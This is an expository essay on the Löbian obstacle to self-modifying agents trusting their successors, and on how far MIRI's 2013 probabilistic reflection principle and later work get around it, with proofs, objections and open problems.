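# How Much Probabilistic Reflection Solved for Self-Modifying Agents

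## Why an agent cannot prove that an equally strong successor is sound

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in the theory of artificial agents that can change their own programs. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its successor is any agent that it builds or turns itself into, including its own later self. Suppose that an agent acts only on what it can prove, and that it must decide whether to create a successor that reasons in the same logic. It needs some assurance that the successor will reach only true conclusions. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the agent from proving this.

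Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI safe. MIRI's researchers and their collaborators then tried to solve it by using probabilities instead of proofs. Their first attempt, in 2013, was a reflection principle that lets an agent be nearly certain of its own probabilities. In 2016 they tried logical inductors, programs that keep revising the probabilities they assign to mathematical statements.

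The problem matters for safety because people may never specify a superintelligent system directly. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) think it likely that people will instead build a generally intelligent system that creates a superintelligent one or becomes one. The reliability of the final system then depends on how well the first one reasoned about it. They note that existing verification methods could check that a "smart" military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that checking an artificial general running a whole war is a different problem. In the abstract accompanying MIRI's *New report* (2015), they describe the initial agent's reasoning about its future versions as one part of making an "intelligence explosion" go well.

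### An agent that acts on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) gave a simple model of such a system in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Their agent has a goal G and a theory T, which consists of a fixed list of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action brings about G. They wanted agents of this design to approve of successors with the same design and goals. This property is called tiling because the design would repeat from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

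They prefer proofs to tests because the risk of error accumulates over many rewrites. A test, such as an average score on sample problems, leaves some chance of a catastrophic flaw in each rewrite. If every rewrite carries an independent risk of one in a thousand, an agent that rewrites itself a thousand times has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. A proof adds no new risk at each step, because if the axioms are true, so are the theorems, however long the chain. Soares and Fallenstein point out that engineers already use formal logic where they want extreme reliability, for example in autopilot software.

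Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not offer the model as a design for a real AI. The agent reasons in first-order logic, which suits the near-deterministic interior of a computer chip but fits most of the world outside it badly. They also thought proof was appropriate only for certain kinds of rewrite at certain stages of development. They defended the model by analogy with chess, arguing that someone who cannot say how to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of writing a good program for a real machine. They conceded that the analogy might not carry over to self-modifying AI.

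### The step that Löb's theorem blocks

An agent A is considering whether to build a successor B with the same theory T, goal G and rule. Under this rule, A may build B only after proving in T that building B brings about G.

1. B takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action brings about G. A can establish this by reading B's program.
2. So, whatever action B takes, T proves that the action brings about G.
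3. So the action does bring about G.
4. So building B brings about G.

The difficulty is in step 3, which infers that a statement is true because T proves it. This inference is valid only if T is sound, meaning that everything T proves is true. A human designer readily accepts this step, since anyone who gives T to an agent presumably believes T's theorems, but A has to make the same inference inside T.

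Here φ is the statement that B's action brings about G, and □φ is the statement that T proves φ. To carry out step 3, A needs T to prove □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, φ is true"). By Löb's theorem, if a consistent theory proves "if this sentence is provable, it is true", it already proves the sentence. This holds for theories with, roughly, enough arithmetic to express and prove basic facts about their own proofs.

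Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true. But T fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

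If T proves □φ → φ for every action open to B, then T already proves that each of those actions brings about G, so A would approve anything. If T does not prove these statements, the argument stops at step 3, and A cannot approve B even though B is a copy of A.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same problem in an agent without an all-or-nothing goal. Their agent compares expected utilities and closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite worthwhile. The agent has a fallback policy, which might be "do nothing", and a component called the suggester, which nobody has to trust. The suggester proposes an action along with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback action. If the proof passes a mechanical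 check, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise it falls back. A designer who believes that T is sound can see that this agent does no worse than the fallback.

Now suppose the proposed action is to rewrite the agent into a new agent of the same type. Fallenstein and Soares grant the agent two facts. First, the expected utility of the rewrite is an average, over what the agent might observe next, of what the new agent's choices will yield (with a further term for the possibility that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down). Second, the new fallback policy would do at least as well as the old one. The agent must still prove that the new agent never does worse than the new fallback policy. From the new agent's program, T proves that each of its choices is either the fallback action or an action that some proof certifies as at least as good. But to conclude from the existence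 of such a proof that the action is in fact at least as good, the agent again needs soundness.

Fallenstein and Soares then tried both options. Adding the soundness of T to T as an axiom completed the proof, but by Löb's theorem T then also proved the absurd result that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback action. The axiom in fact makes T inconsistent. Applied to the sentence "0 = 1", it amounts to a claim that T is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem, a consistent T cannot prove that. When they instead used ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with nothing added, the proof failed, and the agent could not justify even an obviously safe rewrite.

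### A ladder that runs out

A theory can, however, prove the soundness of a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms to the effect that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on. Adding only the consistency of the previous theory would not be enough in general, because a consistent theory can still prove false things. Logicians usually show that ZFC is consistent by assuming that a certain very large infinite set (a strongly inaccessible cardinal) exists, and the same assumption implies that every theory in the sequence is consistent.

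An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, because T₁₀₀ contains the axioms needed for step 3. That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈, and so on. After 100 rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and has no lower rung to give a successor. Fallenstein and Soares use the example of T₇, which allows seven rewrites. Starting at a higher rung only delays the point at which the rungs run out. An agent that rewrote itself every hour would use up 100 rungs in a little over four days.

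A one-line correction uses up as much of the ladder as a complete redesign, and Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving system to modify itself regularly while leaving most of its architecture alone most of the time. Each generation also reasons in a weaker theory than its parent did, which is an odd result for self-improvement. They call this "solution" (their quotation marks) unsatisfactory, but hope that it points towards something better. There are other workarounds without probabilities. One uses an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one sound for a restricted class of statements (such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world"), so that an agent can justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

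### The Vingean principle

A could seemingly avoid this problem by working out what B will do in each situation and checking those actions one by one, instead of relying on B's proofs. A would then have its own proof for every action, so it would not need to assume that B's proofs are sound.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle requires an agent to approve a successor by abstract reasoning, without predicting its particular actions. They named it after Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer and computer scientist who stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of beings smarter than themselves. Soares and Fallenstein explain that a parent able to check what its successor would do in all scenarios would already know every action the successor was going to take, so the successor would be no smarter than the parent.

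The obstacle matters because of this principle. An agent that follows it has to reason about how its successor reasons, and the most natural argument for trusting a successor that reasons as the agent does is that the agent's own reasoning is sound. Soares and Fallenstein would like agents to be able to argue this way, but a theory that applies the argument to itself becomes inconsistent.

Knowing the successor's exact design does not help. *A simple model of the loebstacle* describes a chain of nearly identical agents, each of which chooses Continue, Quit or Explode. Quit yields 0 and Explode yields −10. Continue yields a small reward, which halves at each link of the chain, plus whatever results from the next agent's choice. Each agent goes through a list of possible utilities from highest to lowest and takes the first action for which Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole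 numbers, proves that the action achieves at least that utility. If no later agent explodes, every agent should continue. But to value Continue, an agent must predict the next agent's choice, and its reason for confidence is that the next agent also acts on proofs in Peano arithmetic. The first agent knows exactly which agents follow it, but it still cannot infer that what they prove is true.

### What a solution has to do

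The ladder shows that an approach can formally get around Löb's theorem and still achieve little. Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Soares described what they wanted from a solution and what their own partial solutions lacked. Their remarks suggest six questions to ask about any proposal.

1. Does trust survive at equal strength? Tiling requires that an agent approve a successor highly similar to itself, and that the successor be able to do the same in turn. The ladder fails here.

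2. Can the trust license an action? It is not enough for an agent to hold a favourable opinion of its successor; the opinion has to feed into a rule that tells the agent to go ahead with the rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff managed only what they called a very crude extension to probabilities and expected utility, and they left open the problem of a basic decision criterion for probabilistic agents. Part of the trouble is that proof is monotonic and probability is not. A theorem stays a theorem whatever else the agent learns, while new evidence can overturn a probable conclusion, so an agent cannot simply act on the first favourable argument that it finds.

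3. Can a computer do the reasoning? Soares and Fallenstein ask for ways of assigning probabilities to logical sentences that a bounded reasoner can at least approximate. They mention one attractive assignment, due to Marcus Hutter and colleagues, that no computable process can approximate, as Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff add a difficulty about decisions: a bounded agent cannot find the best possible action, and a rule of accepting any action that is good enough is too weak.

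4. Does the guarantee hold at the time of the decision? An agent rewrites itself on a particular day. If a theory promises only that the agent's judgement will become reliable eventually, it leaves open how large the error may be on that day, and the case for proofs rested on keeping the risk of each rewrite out of the total.

5. Does it cover successors other than the agent's later self? Soares and Fallenstein pose the problem for any agent that constructs agents more intelligent than itself. Fallenstein and Soares want an agent to weigh a radical change of architecture with the same tools that it applies to an action that leaves its code untouched.

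6. Does the agent still behave sensibly? Too much trust is also dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants a button pressed, no matter when, and that puts off pressing it forever because it always trusts a later self to do it. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in plain ZFC cannot justify the delay and so presses the button, and on their view a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

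Probability seemed to offer a way around this obstacle because Löb's theorem is about what a theory can prove, and an agent can consider its successor's conclusions very probably true without claiming to have proved them. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. But as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport point out in *Understanding Trust* (2025), he did not show that such agents tile.

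## The 2013 probabilistic reflection principle and what its authors claimed for it

In the argument for building B, the agent moves from "T proves φ" to φ. To justify that move for every φ at once, it would like to assert the sentence "everything that T proves is true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* describes a sentence of this form as the most natural and full expression of a theory's soundness. But to express it, T's language would need a truth predicate, a formula that holds of exactly the true sentences.

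Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem of 1936 rules this out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) states the theorem for arithmetic. No formula True in the language of arithmetic satisfies True('φ') ↔ φ for every sentence φ, where 'φ' is a number that encodes φ. *Non-standard Models of Arithmetic 15* (2020) describes the theorem as a direct transcription of the liar paradox. By Gödel's diagonal lemma, for any property that a formula can express, there is a sentence that holds exactly when that sentence has the property. For the property "not true", this gives a sentence G with G ↔ ¬True('G'). A truth predicate would also give G ↔ True('G'), so G would be true exactly when it was not.

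One standard response among logicians is to discuss the truth of a language only from a richer language, whose own truth needs a richer one still. This helps a self-modifying agent little because, much as in the ladder of theories, no level covers itself. Another response is to let sentences like G be neither true nor false. In 2013 Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Yudkowsky, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google proposed instead, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, that a language which cannot contain its own truth predicate could still contain its own probabilities. In the extract in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, they object to undefined sentences because the language cannot test whether a sentence is undefined and nothing limits how many sentences are. Many harmless self-referential properties become undefined along with the paradoxes.

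### What the principle requires

Let T be a theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and let P assign every sentence a number from 0 to 1. P must be coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability and assigns 1 to every sentence provable in T. In particular, the probability of φ must equal the probability of "φ and ψ" plus the probability of "φ and not ψ".

This is a stronger demand than it may seem. In the online discussion of the paper, someone asked why P could not give 1 to provable sentences, 0 to refutable ones and 0.5 to everything else. The reply was an example from set theory. The usual axioms without the axiom of choice neither prove nor refute any of these statements: the axiom of choice is false; it is true and the continuum hypothesis (a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets) is false; both are true. The three statements exclude one another, so they cannot all have probability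 0.5.

A coherent assignment is equivalent to a weighting of possible worlds. These worlds are the models of T, the structures in which all the axioms of T hold, and P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true.

Now add a symbol Pr to the language, so that "Pr('φ') < 0.5" is a sentence and has a probability of its own. P is the assignment itself, seen from outside, and Pr is the language's name for it. Nothing yet makes them agree. As *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* points out, a coherent P could give φ probability 1 while giving probability 0 to the sentence "Pr('φ') = 1". The probabilistic reflection principle closes this gap:

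If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr('φ') < b) = 1.

The principle applies to every sentence φ of the enlarged language, including sentences that contain Pr, and to all rational numbers a and b. If P(φ) is 0.7312, then P gives probability 1 to "Pr('φ') is between 0.73 and 0.74", and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.7312. The endpoints may lie below 0 or above 1, so the principle also covers a sentence whose probability is exactly 1. In that case, P gives probability 1 to "Pr('φ') is between 0.99 and 2".

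The principle also implies a partial converse. If P gives any positive probability to "Pr('φ') is at least a and at most b", then P(φ) is at least a and at most b. If P(φ) were above b, for example, the principle would require P to give probability 1 to "Pr('φ') > b", so the original claim would have probability 0.

### A liar sentence with probabilities

Let G be the sentence "P gives G a probability less than 0.5". In symbols, G ↔ Pr('G') < 0.5.

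1. Suppose that P(G) is above 0.5. By the principle, P gives probability 1 to "Pr('G') > 0.5". This contradicts G, so P(G) must be 0.
2. Suppose that P(G) is below 0.5. By the principle, P gives probability 1 to "Pr('G') < 0.5". This is equivalent to G, so P(G) must be 1.

Both suppositions refute themselves, so P(G) is exactly 0.5.

Someone reasoning about the system from outside can reach this conclusion, but P cannot give probability 1 to "Pr('G') = 0.5". That sentence implies that G is false, so G would then have probability 0. Since G is equivalent to "Pr('G') < 0.5", P gives that sentence probability 0.5 and gives the other 0.5 to "Pr('G') is at least 0.5". Yet P gives probability 1 to "Pr('G') is between 0.499 and 0.501", and to the same claim for any narrower interval centered on 0.5, so it is uncertain only about which side of 0.5 its own probability falls on.

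Yudkowsky presented the result with a similar example in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013): "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." His ideal reasoner gives the statement a probability of 30 per cent. When asked about that probability, it sees about a 30 per cent chance that the figure is slightly below 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is slightly above, but it is sure that the figure is above 0.2999.

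For every n, P can be certain that Pr('G') is within 1/n of 0.5 without being certain that it is exactly 0.5. This is consistent because P gives probability 1 to infinitely many separate sentences, one for each distance 1/n. A model can satisfy all of them while its value for Pr('G') differs from 0.5 by an infinitesimal, a quantity that is not zero but is smaller than every 1/n. Models containing such quantities are called non-standard, and P has to use them. Consider the sentence "P gives this sentence probability 0". Its probability must be 0, because the principle would turn any higher value into certainty that the sentence is false. P is then certain that the sentence is false, and so that its probability is not 0. For every n, P is also certain that this probability is smaller than 1/n.

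### Why such an assignment exists

The calculation shows how P must treat G if some P satisfies the principle. Christiano and his co-authors proved that such a P exists by using a fixed-point theorem, a kind of theorem which guarantees, under certain conditions, that a rule for moving points around a space leaves some point where it is. Their proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Let A be the set of all coherent assignments for the enlarged language that give the axioms of T probability 1.
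2. For any P in A, list the sentences that describe it correctly: "a < Pr('φ') < b" for every φ and every interval that contains P(φ). Let f(P) be the set of all assignments in A that give every sentence on this list probability 1.
3. There is always at least one assignment in f(P). The axioms of T do not mention Pr, so one can take any model of T and interpret Pr in it as P. Every sentence on the list is true in this model, so the assignment that puts all its weight on this model belongs to f(P).
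4. By an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some P belongs to its own f(P). This P gives probability 1 to every sentence that describes it correctly, which is what the principle requires.

Step 3 alone is not enough, because the assignment it produces gives every sentence either 0 or 1 and so describes P correctly without being P. Kakutani's theorem also requires A to be convex, which it is because a mixture of two coherent assignments (30 per cent of one and 70 per cent of the other, say) is coherent. The same goes for each f(P). A must also be compact, which here means roughly that any infinite sequence of assignments in A contains a subsequence that approaches, sentence by sentence, an assignment in A. Finally, if P₁, P₂ and so on approach P, and assignments that correctly describe each of them approach some P′, then P′ must correctly describe P.

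### The price of consistency

The last condition holds because the inequalities are strict. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, and P₁, P₂ and so on approach P, then eventually their values for φ are also strictly between a and b. The assignments that describe them then give probability 1 to "a < Pr('φ') < b", and so does the limit of those assignments. This can fail if the interval includes its endpoints. The values 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on all lie outside the interval from 0 to 0.5, but their limit, 0.5, lies inside it. An assignment describing the limit would have to give probability 1 to the statement that the value is in the interval, although no assignment describing the sequence had to.

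No proof could extend the principle to intervals that include their endpoints, because the liar sentence refutes that version. As before, P(G) would have to be 0.5. But if the principle applied to the interval containing only 0.5, P would have to give probability 1 to "Pr('G') = 0.5", so P(G) would also have to be 0.

Making the principle an "if and only if" while keeping the strict inequalities also leads to a contradiction. Let H be the sentence "P assigns H a probability less than 1". The two-way principle would make P(H) less than 1 exactly when P assigns probability 1 to "Pr('H') < 1". Since "Pr('H') < 1" is equivalent to H, P(H) would be less than 1 exactly when it was 1.

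Philosophers who study self-referential probability have run into the same limit. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, discusses the seemingly harmless rule that anyone who gives φ probability x should be certain of doing so. This rule conflicts with the laws of probability in a language whose sentences can refer to their own probabilities. A much weaker rule says only that anyone certain of φ should be certain that they are certain of it. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that even this rule is inconsistent, given some modest background principles. The proof uses a sentence λ equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". Under the rule, certainty of λ would bring certainty that λ has probability 1, and therefore certainty that λ is false. So λ does not have probability 1. But this argument proves λ, and whatever the theory proves has probability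 1.

Campbell-Moore says the 2013 theorem shows that the laws of probability are consistent with an approximate version of introspection that applies only to open intervals. She calls the result interesting but instead reformulates the introspection rule with a truth predicate and relies on a consistent theory of truth to avoid the paradox. The 2013 approach has the advantage that it leaves classical logic and ordinary probability theory unchanged. It gives up only exact knowledge of an agent's own probabilities, which the agent does not need for most practical purposes.

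### What MIRI and Yudkowsky claimed

Christiano came up with the idea. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano brought it to a week-long MIRI workshop, where the four of them proved that one version after another could not work or would not yield self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found a version that looked as if it might work. Christiano presented the result at Harvard that October, and MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* credits a series of workshops with developing it further.

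MIRI announced that the framework could circumvent many classical paradoxes of self-reference, and that it seemed to provide the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. It called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The paper's introduction claims, a little more carefully, that a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function, and that this requires giving up very little because people must already treat most meaningful assertions as more or less probable.

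"Loophole" is fair if it means that Tarski's theorem does not apply to the principle. The theorem still holds, and the enlarged language still has no truth predicate. It does have a term for its own probabilities that is correct to within any margin above zero, which Tarski's argument does not rule out.

Yudkowsky praised the mathematics of the result as "a possible fundamental triumph" over Tarski's theorem, but he said explicitly that it did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Nobody could claim that it did, he said, without a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. The group had not yet worked out whether the theory got around the obstacle. He was even more cautious about a possible application to set theory, which he thought "could easily not work out at all". The hope was to let any condition define a set, as in the naive set theory that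 Bertrand Russell's paradox showed to be inconsistent, by requiring only that the probabilities match. The set of all sets that do not contain themselves would then contain itself with probability one half.

### Objections from the first readers

The paper drew interest from professional mathematicians. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, started a Google+ thread about the draft, and Yudkowsky directed his readers to it. Baez then wrote a longer blog post about the draft. One commenter on Yudkowsky's own post was pleased that Baez and Timothy Gowers seemed to be taking an interest, and other commenters went through the draft line by line.

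One of them showed that the main theorem, as printed, was trivial. It covered only sentences that do not mention probabilities, so P could satisfy it by giving every sentence either 0 or 1. The restriction turned out to be a misprint. The proof covered the whole enlarged language, where the liar sentence must have probability 0.5, which rules out the trivial solution.

Abram Demski worried that the principle holds in only one direction. He compared it with theories of truth that count too many sentences as true, and he asked what stopped P from giving probability 1 to every claim about its own values. The answer was that coherence prevents this, since P cannot be certain both that Pr('φ') is above 0.5 and that it is below 0.5. The partial converse also follows from this. Christiano would have preferred exact statements but was happy to live with the limitation, which he compared to the way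 programmers avoid testing whether two decimal numbers are exactly equal. Someone else would have accepted the margin of error more readily if there were a proof that nothing better was possible. The authors had tried intervals that include their endpoints, with "no luck so far".

Stuart Armstrong found a consequence that seems more worrying for an agent. Take H again, the sentence "P gives H a probability less than 1". If P(H) were less than 1, the principle would require P to give H probability 1, which is a contradiction. So P(H) is 1, which makes H false, and P gives probability 1 to a false sentence about itself. The error is infinitesimal, because P is only wrong about whether its probability for H is 1 or very slightly less. But an agent that treats probability 1 as a guarantee of truth will sometimes be mistaken, and it can't identify those cases from the probability alone.

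Another objection was that the theorem adds Pr to the language as a new symbol without showing that the language could already define the assignment. The critic thought the principles "lack teeth" without such a definition. This matters for an agent, which would have to calculate its probabilities by a definite procedure that it could describe to itself.

### An assignment that no computer can calculate

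The fixed-point theorem shows that a suitable P exists but gives no method for finding it. One reader removed the proof's reliance on the axiom of choice, but this does not produce an algorithm. No algorithm can compute P, because P must give 1 to everything that T proves and 0 to everything that T refutes. As a commenter pointed out, no program that always returns an answer can even put all the theorems of Peano arithmetic above one half and all the refutable sentences below it. Relaxing the reflection principle would therefore not help.

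*Inductive Coherence* (2016) also concludes that a coherent assignment cannot represent uncertainty about the outputs of computations. If a program halts, T can prove what it outputs, so P gives the correct output probability 1 before anyone has run the program. This fits badly with the Vingean principle, which concerns a parent that cannot work out what its successor will do. If the successor is an ordinary program, a parent with coherent probabilities already knows what it will choose on any given input. Coherence excludes the logical uncertainty that a parent needs when it cannot predict its successor, meaning uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that take too much computation to work out.

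Sam Eisenstat and a co-author later supplied part of what was missing in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*. They constructed an assignment that satisfies the reflection principle for its own defining formula, which answers the objection about definability. The assignment is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses for each sentence that converge to the right probability, but can never signal that it has finished. The construction limits what the base theory can prove about the assignment, so that the theory cannot refute the reflection sentences. The post calls the method "technical and not fundamental". The assignment would also be of limited use to an agent that must decide now whether to rewrite itself, because limit-computability does not bound how far the current guess is from the final value.

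### Self-knowledge and permission to act

An agent also needs a rule for turning its probabilities into decisions, and one reader of Yudkowsky's post described how this could go wrong. In the example, the agent values each action by the payoff it expects given that it takes that action. Let K be the sentence "P gives K a probability less than 0.1", so that P(K) is 0.1. Action A pays 10 if K is false and nothing if K is true. Action B pays 5 either way. A's expected payoff should be 9, so the agent ought to choose A.

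There appears, though, to be an assignment that satisfies the principle and on which the agent always chooses B. The agent assigns probability 0 to choosing A and, conditional on choosing A, a probability above 0.5 to K. On that estimate A is worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B, which is consistent with the probability of 0 for A. The principle cannot exclude this assignment because the conditional probability is a ratio of two quantities that are both zero or infinitesimal, and the principle does not constrain such ratios.

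Another participant had run into similar problems and tentatively concluded that the principle was too weak for agents of this kind. They also sketched an agent that calculates the payoff of each action without first assuming it will take that action. In games, its choices would form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The agent would defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and the participant thought that a better theory would need further insights.

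The 2013 principle improves on the ladder of theories in one way, because the assignment describes its own probabilities in its own language, with no stronger theory above it. But this gives an agent knowledge only of its current probabilities. To approve a successor, the agent also needs reason to believe that the successor's conclusions are likely to be true, and the successor's probabilities will differ from its own because the successor will have learned more. One defender of the paper described the aim as being able to have thoughts like "Everything I think is pretty likely to be true". That is a claim about all of one's beliefs together, but the theorem supplies only separate claims about each sentence.

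P in fact assigns probability 0 to the general claim. The reflection principle can be written as one sentence of the enlarged language: "for all φ, a and b, if a < Pr('φ') < b, then Pr assigns probability 1 to the sentence a < Pr('φ') < b." For H and the interval from −1 to 1, this implies that if Pr('H') is less than 1, then Pr assigns probability 1 to "Pr('H') < 1". That sentence is equivalent to H, so Pr('H') would be 1, which is a contradiction. The principle therefore implies that Pr('H') is not less than 1, and so that H is false. But P(H) is 1, so P must assign probability 0 to this case, and therefore to the general principle. An agent with these probabilities obeys the reflection principle for every sentence, yet it is certain that the principle, stated in its own language, is false. This is a serious problem under the Vingean principle, because a parent that cannot check its successor's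 conclusions individually has to rely on general claims.

The agent's confidence in its axioms is limited too. One of the authors noted in the discussion that P gives a positive probability to the sentence "the axioms are inconsistent". *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* points out that the original theorem does not show that P is certain of its own coherence. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* suggests that Löb's theorem might also return in another form. That work grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of the theorem for sentences such as "this sentence is probably true".

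## Tests of the 2013 logic: Löb-type limits and the agent that never acts

When Yudkowsky announced the 2013 result, nobody knew whether the new logic got around the Löbian obstacle. Researchers at and around MIRI tried to find out in two ways. They looked for a version of Löb's theorem that holds for probabilities, which would bring the obstacle back, and they worked out what an agent that acts on the logic's probabilities would do.

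### A Löb theorem for probabilities

In 2013, Armstrong looked for a probabilistic Löb theorem, drawing on results from a MIRI workshop. He wrote □ᵃQ for the claim that Q has a probability of at least 1 − a, so when a = 0.05, Q is at least 95 per cent probable. The theorem would be that, for any a below 1, a system that proves □ᵃQ → Q also proves Q. If this were true, an agent could not prove even "if my copy is 95 per cent sure of Q, then Q" unless it could already prove Q.

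Löb's proof relies on three facts about provability: if T proves A, it also proves that A is provable; T can prove this general fact about itself; and T proves that its theorems obey modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and "if A, then B" to B. Armstrong gave each fact a counterpart that allows for error.

1. If the system proves A, it proves □ᵃA for every a above 0.
2. The system proves □ᵃA → □ᶜ□ᵃ⁺ᵇA for all b and c above 0. If A is at least 95 per cent probable, for instance, the system is nearly certain that A is at least 94.9 per cent probable.
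3. The system proves that errors add up: □ᵃ(A → B) → (□ᵇA → □ᵃ⁺ᵇB).

The outcome depends on the error b in the second rule. The error has a justification besides blocking Löb's theorem, because the reflection principle covers only open intervals, and the liar sentence would make a P with exact access to its own probabilities inconsistent. With this error, the rule holds in the 2013 logic for any single sentence A. If P(A) is below 0.95, P assigns probability 1 to Pr('A') being below 0.95, so the rule's condition fails. If P(A) is 0.95 or more, applying the reflection principle twice shows that P assigns probability 1 to the conclusion.

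Armstrong then followed Löb's proof as far as he could. He uses letters for the errors, but numbers are easier to follow. Suppose the system proves "if Q is at least 90 per cent probable, then Q". Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is at least 95 per cent probable, then Q". Löb's method is to prove L and then derive Q from it.

1. Suppose that L is at least 96 per cent probable. By the first and third rules, the equivalent sentence "if L is at least 95 per cent probable, then Q" is at least 93 per cent probable, allowing 3 points for error.
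2. By the second rule, "L is at least 95 per cent probable" is itself at least 97 per cent probable.
3. By the third rule, the errors of 7 and 3 points add up to 10, so Q is at least 90 per cent probable.
4. By the assumption about Q, it follows that Q is true.

The system has now proved that Q follows if L is at least 96 per cent probable. But L is the stronger claim that Q follows if L is at least 95 per cent probable, so the system has not proved L. The classical proof has no such gap, because nothing is lost in going from "provable" to "provably provable". A smaller error in the second rule brings the 96 closer to 95 but never makes them equal.

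Another reader wondered whether a different proof of the theorem might work, but Armstrong had already ruled this out with a counterexample. Let F be a contradiction such as "0 = 1", and suppose the system can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1. The system refutes F, so it proves that "not F" is at least 90 per cent probable, and therefore that F is at most 10 per cent probable. This refutes the claim that F is at least 50 per cent probable. Since a conditional with a false condition is true, the system proves "if F is at least 50 per cent probable, then F". If a probabilistic Löb theorem held, the system would then prove that 0 = 1.

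For T to do the same with provability, it would have to prove that "0 = 1" has no proof. This would prove T's own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. A probabilistic system only has to establish that "0 = 1" is improbable. The assumption about sums is part of coherence, and *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* reports a strengthened existence theorem, which states that some P satisfies the reflection principle and is also certain that it is coherent.

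Armstrong noted that one variant might survive, in which A must be true whenever the system proves "if A has any probability above 0, then A". He did not think this a critical flaw, because almost every sentence has some probability above 0, so a system that proves such a conditional has nearly proved A anyway. He concluded that his result was no real problem for identical probabilistic systems that trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin. A reader asked whether defining a self-modifying AI would be another very difficult problem once the Löbian obstacle was overcome. The reply was that this was "pretty much done", although it would need a P that was both defined and computable.

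That reply was too optimistic. Without a probabilistic Löb theorem, a system can assert "if Q is probable, then Q" without thereby proving Q, but that doesn't guarantee that P gives such statements a high probability. The reflection principle does guarantee this, but only for one sentence at a time. For any sentence φ, P gives the conditional "if Pr('φ') is at least 0.99, then φ" a probability of at least 0.99. If P(φ) is below 0.99, P gives probability 1 to the condition being false, and therefore to the conditional. If P(φ) is 0.99 or more, the conditional is at least as probable as φ, because φ implies it.

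This is a probabilistic version of the step from "T proves φ" to φ that Löb's theorem blocked. The bound of 0.99 cannot be improved for every sentence. Let G be equivalent to "Pr('G') is less than 0.99". The conditional for G is then equivalent to G itself, which has a probability of exactly 0.99. Confidence also falls along a chain of successors. If 100 generations each trust the next to 99 per cent and the errors are independent, confidence in the whole chain could be only about 37 per cent.

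### Sentences that support themselves

Löb's theorem also settles the truth-teller sentence "this sentence is provable", which seems free to be either true or false. T proves that the sentence is true whenever it is provable, since this follows from what the sentence means, so by Löb's theorem T proves the sentence itself. Maurmann wanted a probabilistic version of the theorem to settle sentences of the form "P gives this sentence a probability above a", and reported the attempt in *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014).

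The reflection principle leaves three possible values for P(G). If P(G) is above a, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is above a, which is what G claims, so P(G) must be 1. If P(G) is below a, P assigns probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) must be 0. Otherwise P(G) is exactly a. The liar sentence moves its probability back towards the threshold, but a truth-teller moves it to 0 or 1, and the principle does not determine which.

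This matters for agents that reason about one another. Soares and Fallenstein mention work by Bárász and colleagues in 2014 on programs that read each other's code and then play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. By Löb's theorem, two copies of a program both cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will. If each instead cooperates when it gives a probability above 0.9 that the other will, "my copy cooperates" becomes a truth-teller. The 2013 logic then allows a P on which both copies cooperate and, as far as the calculation above shows, one on which neither does.

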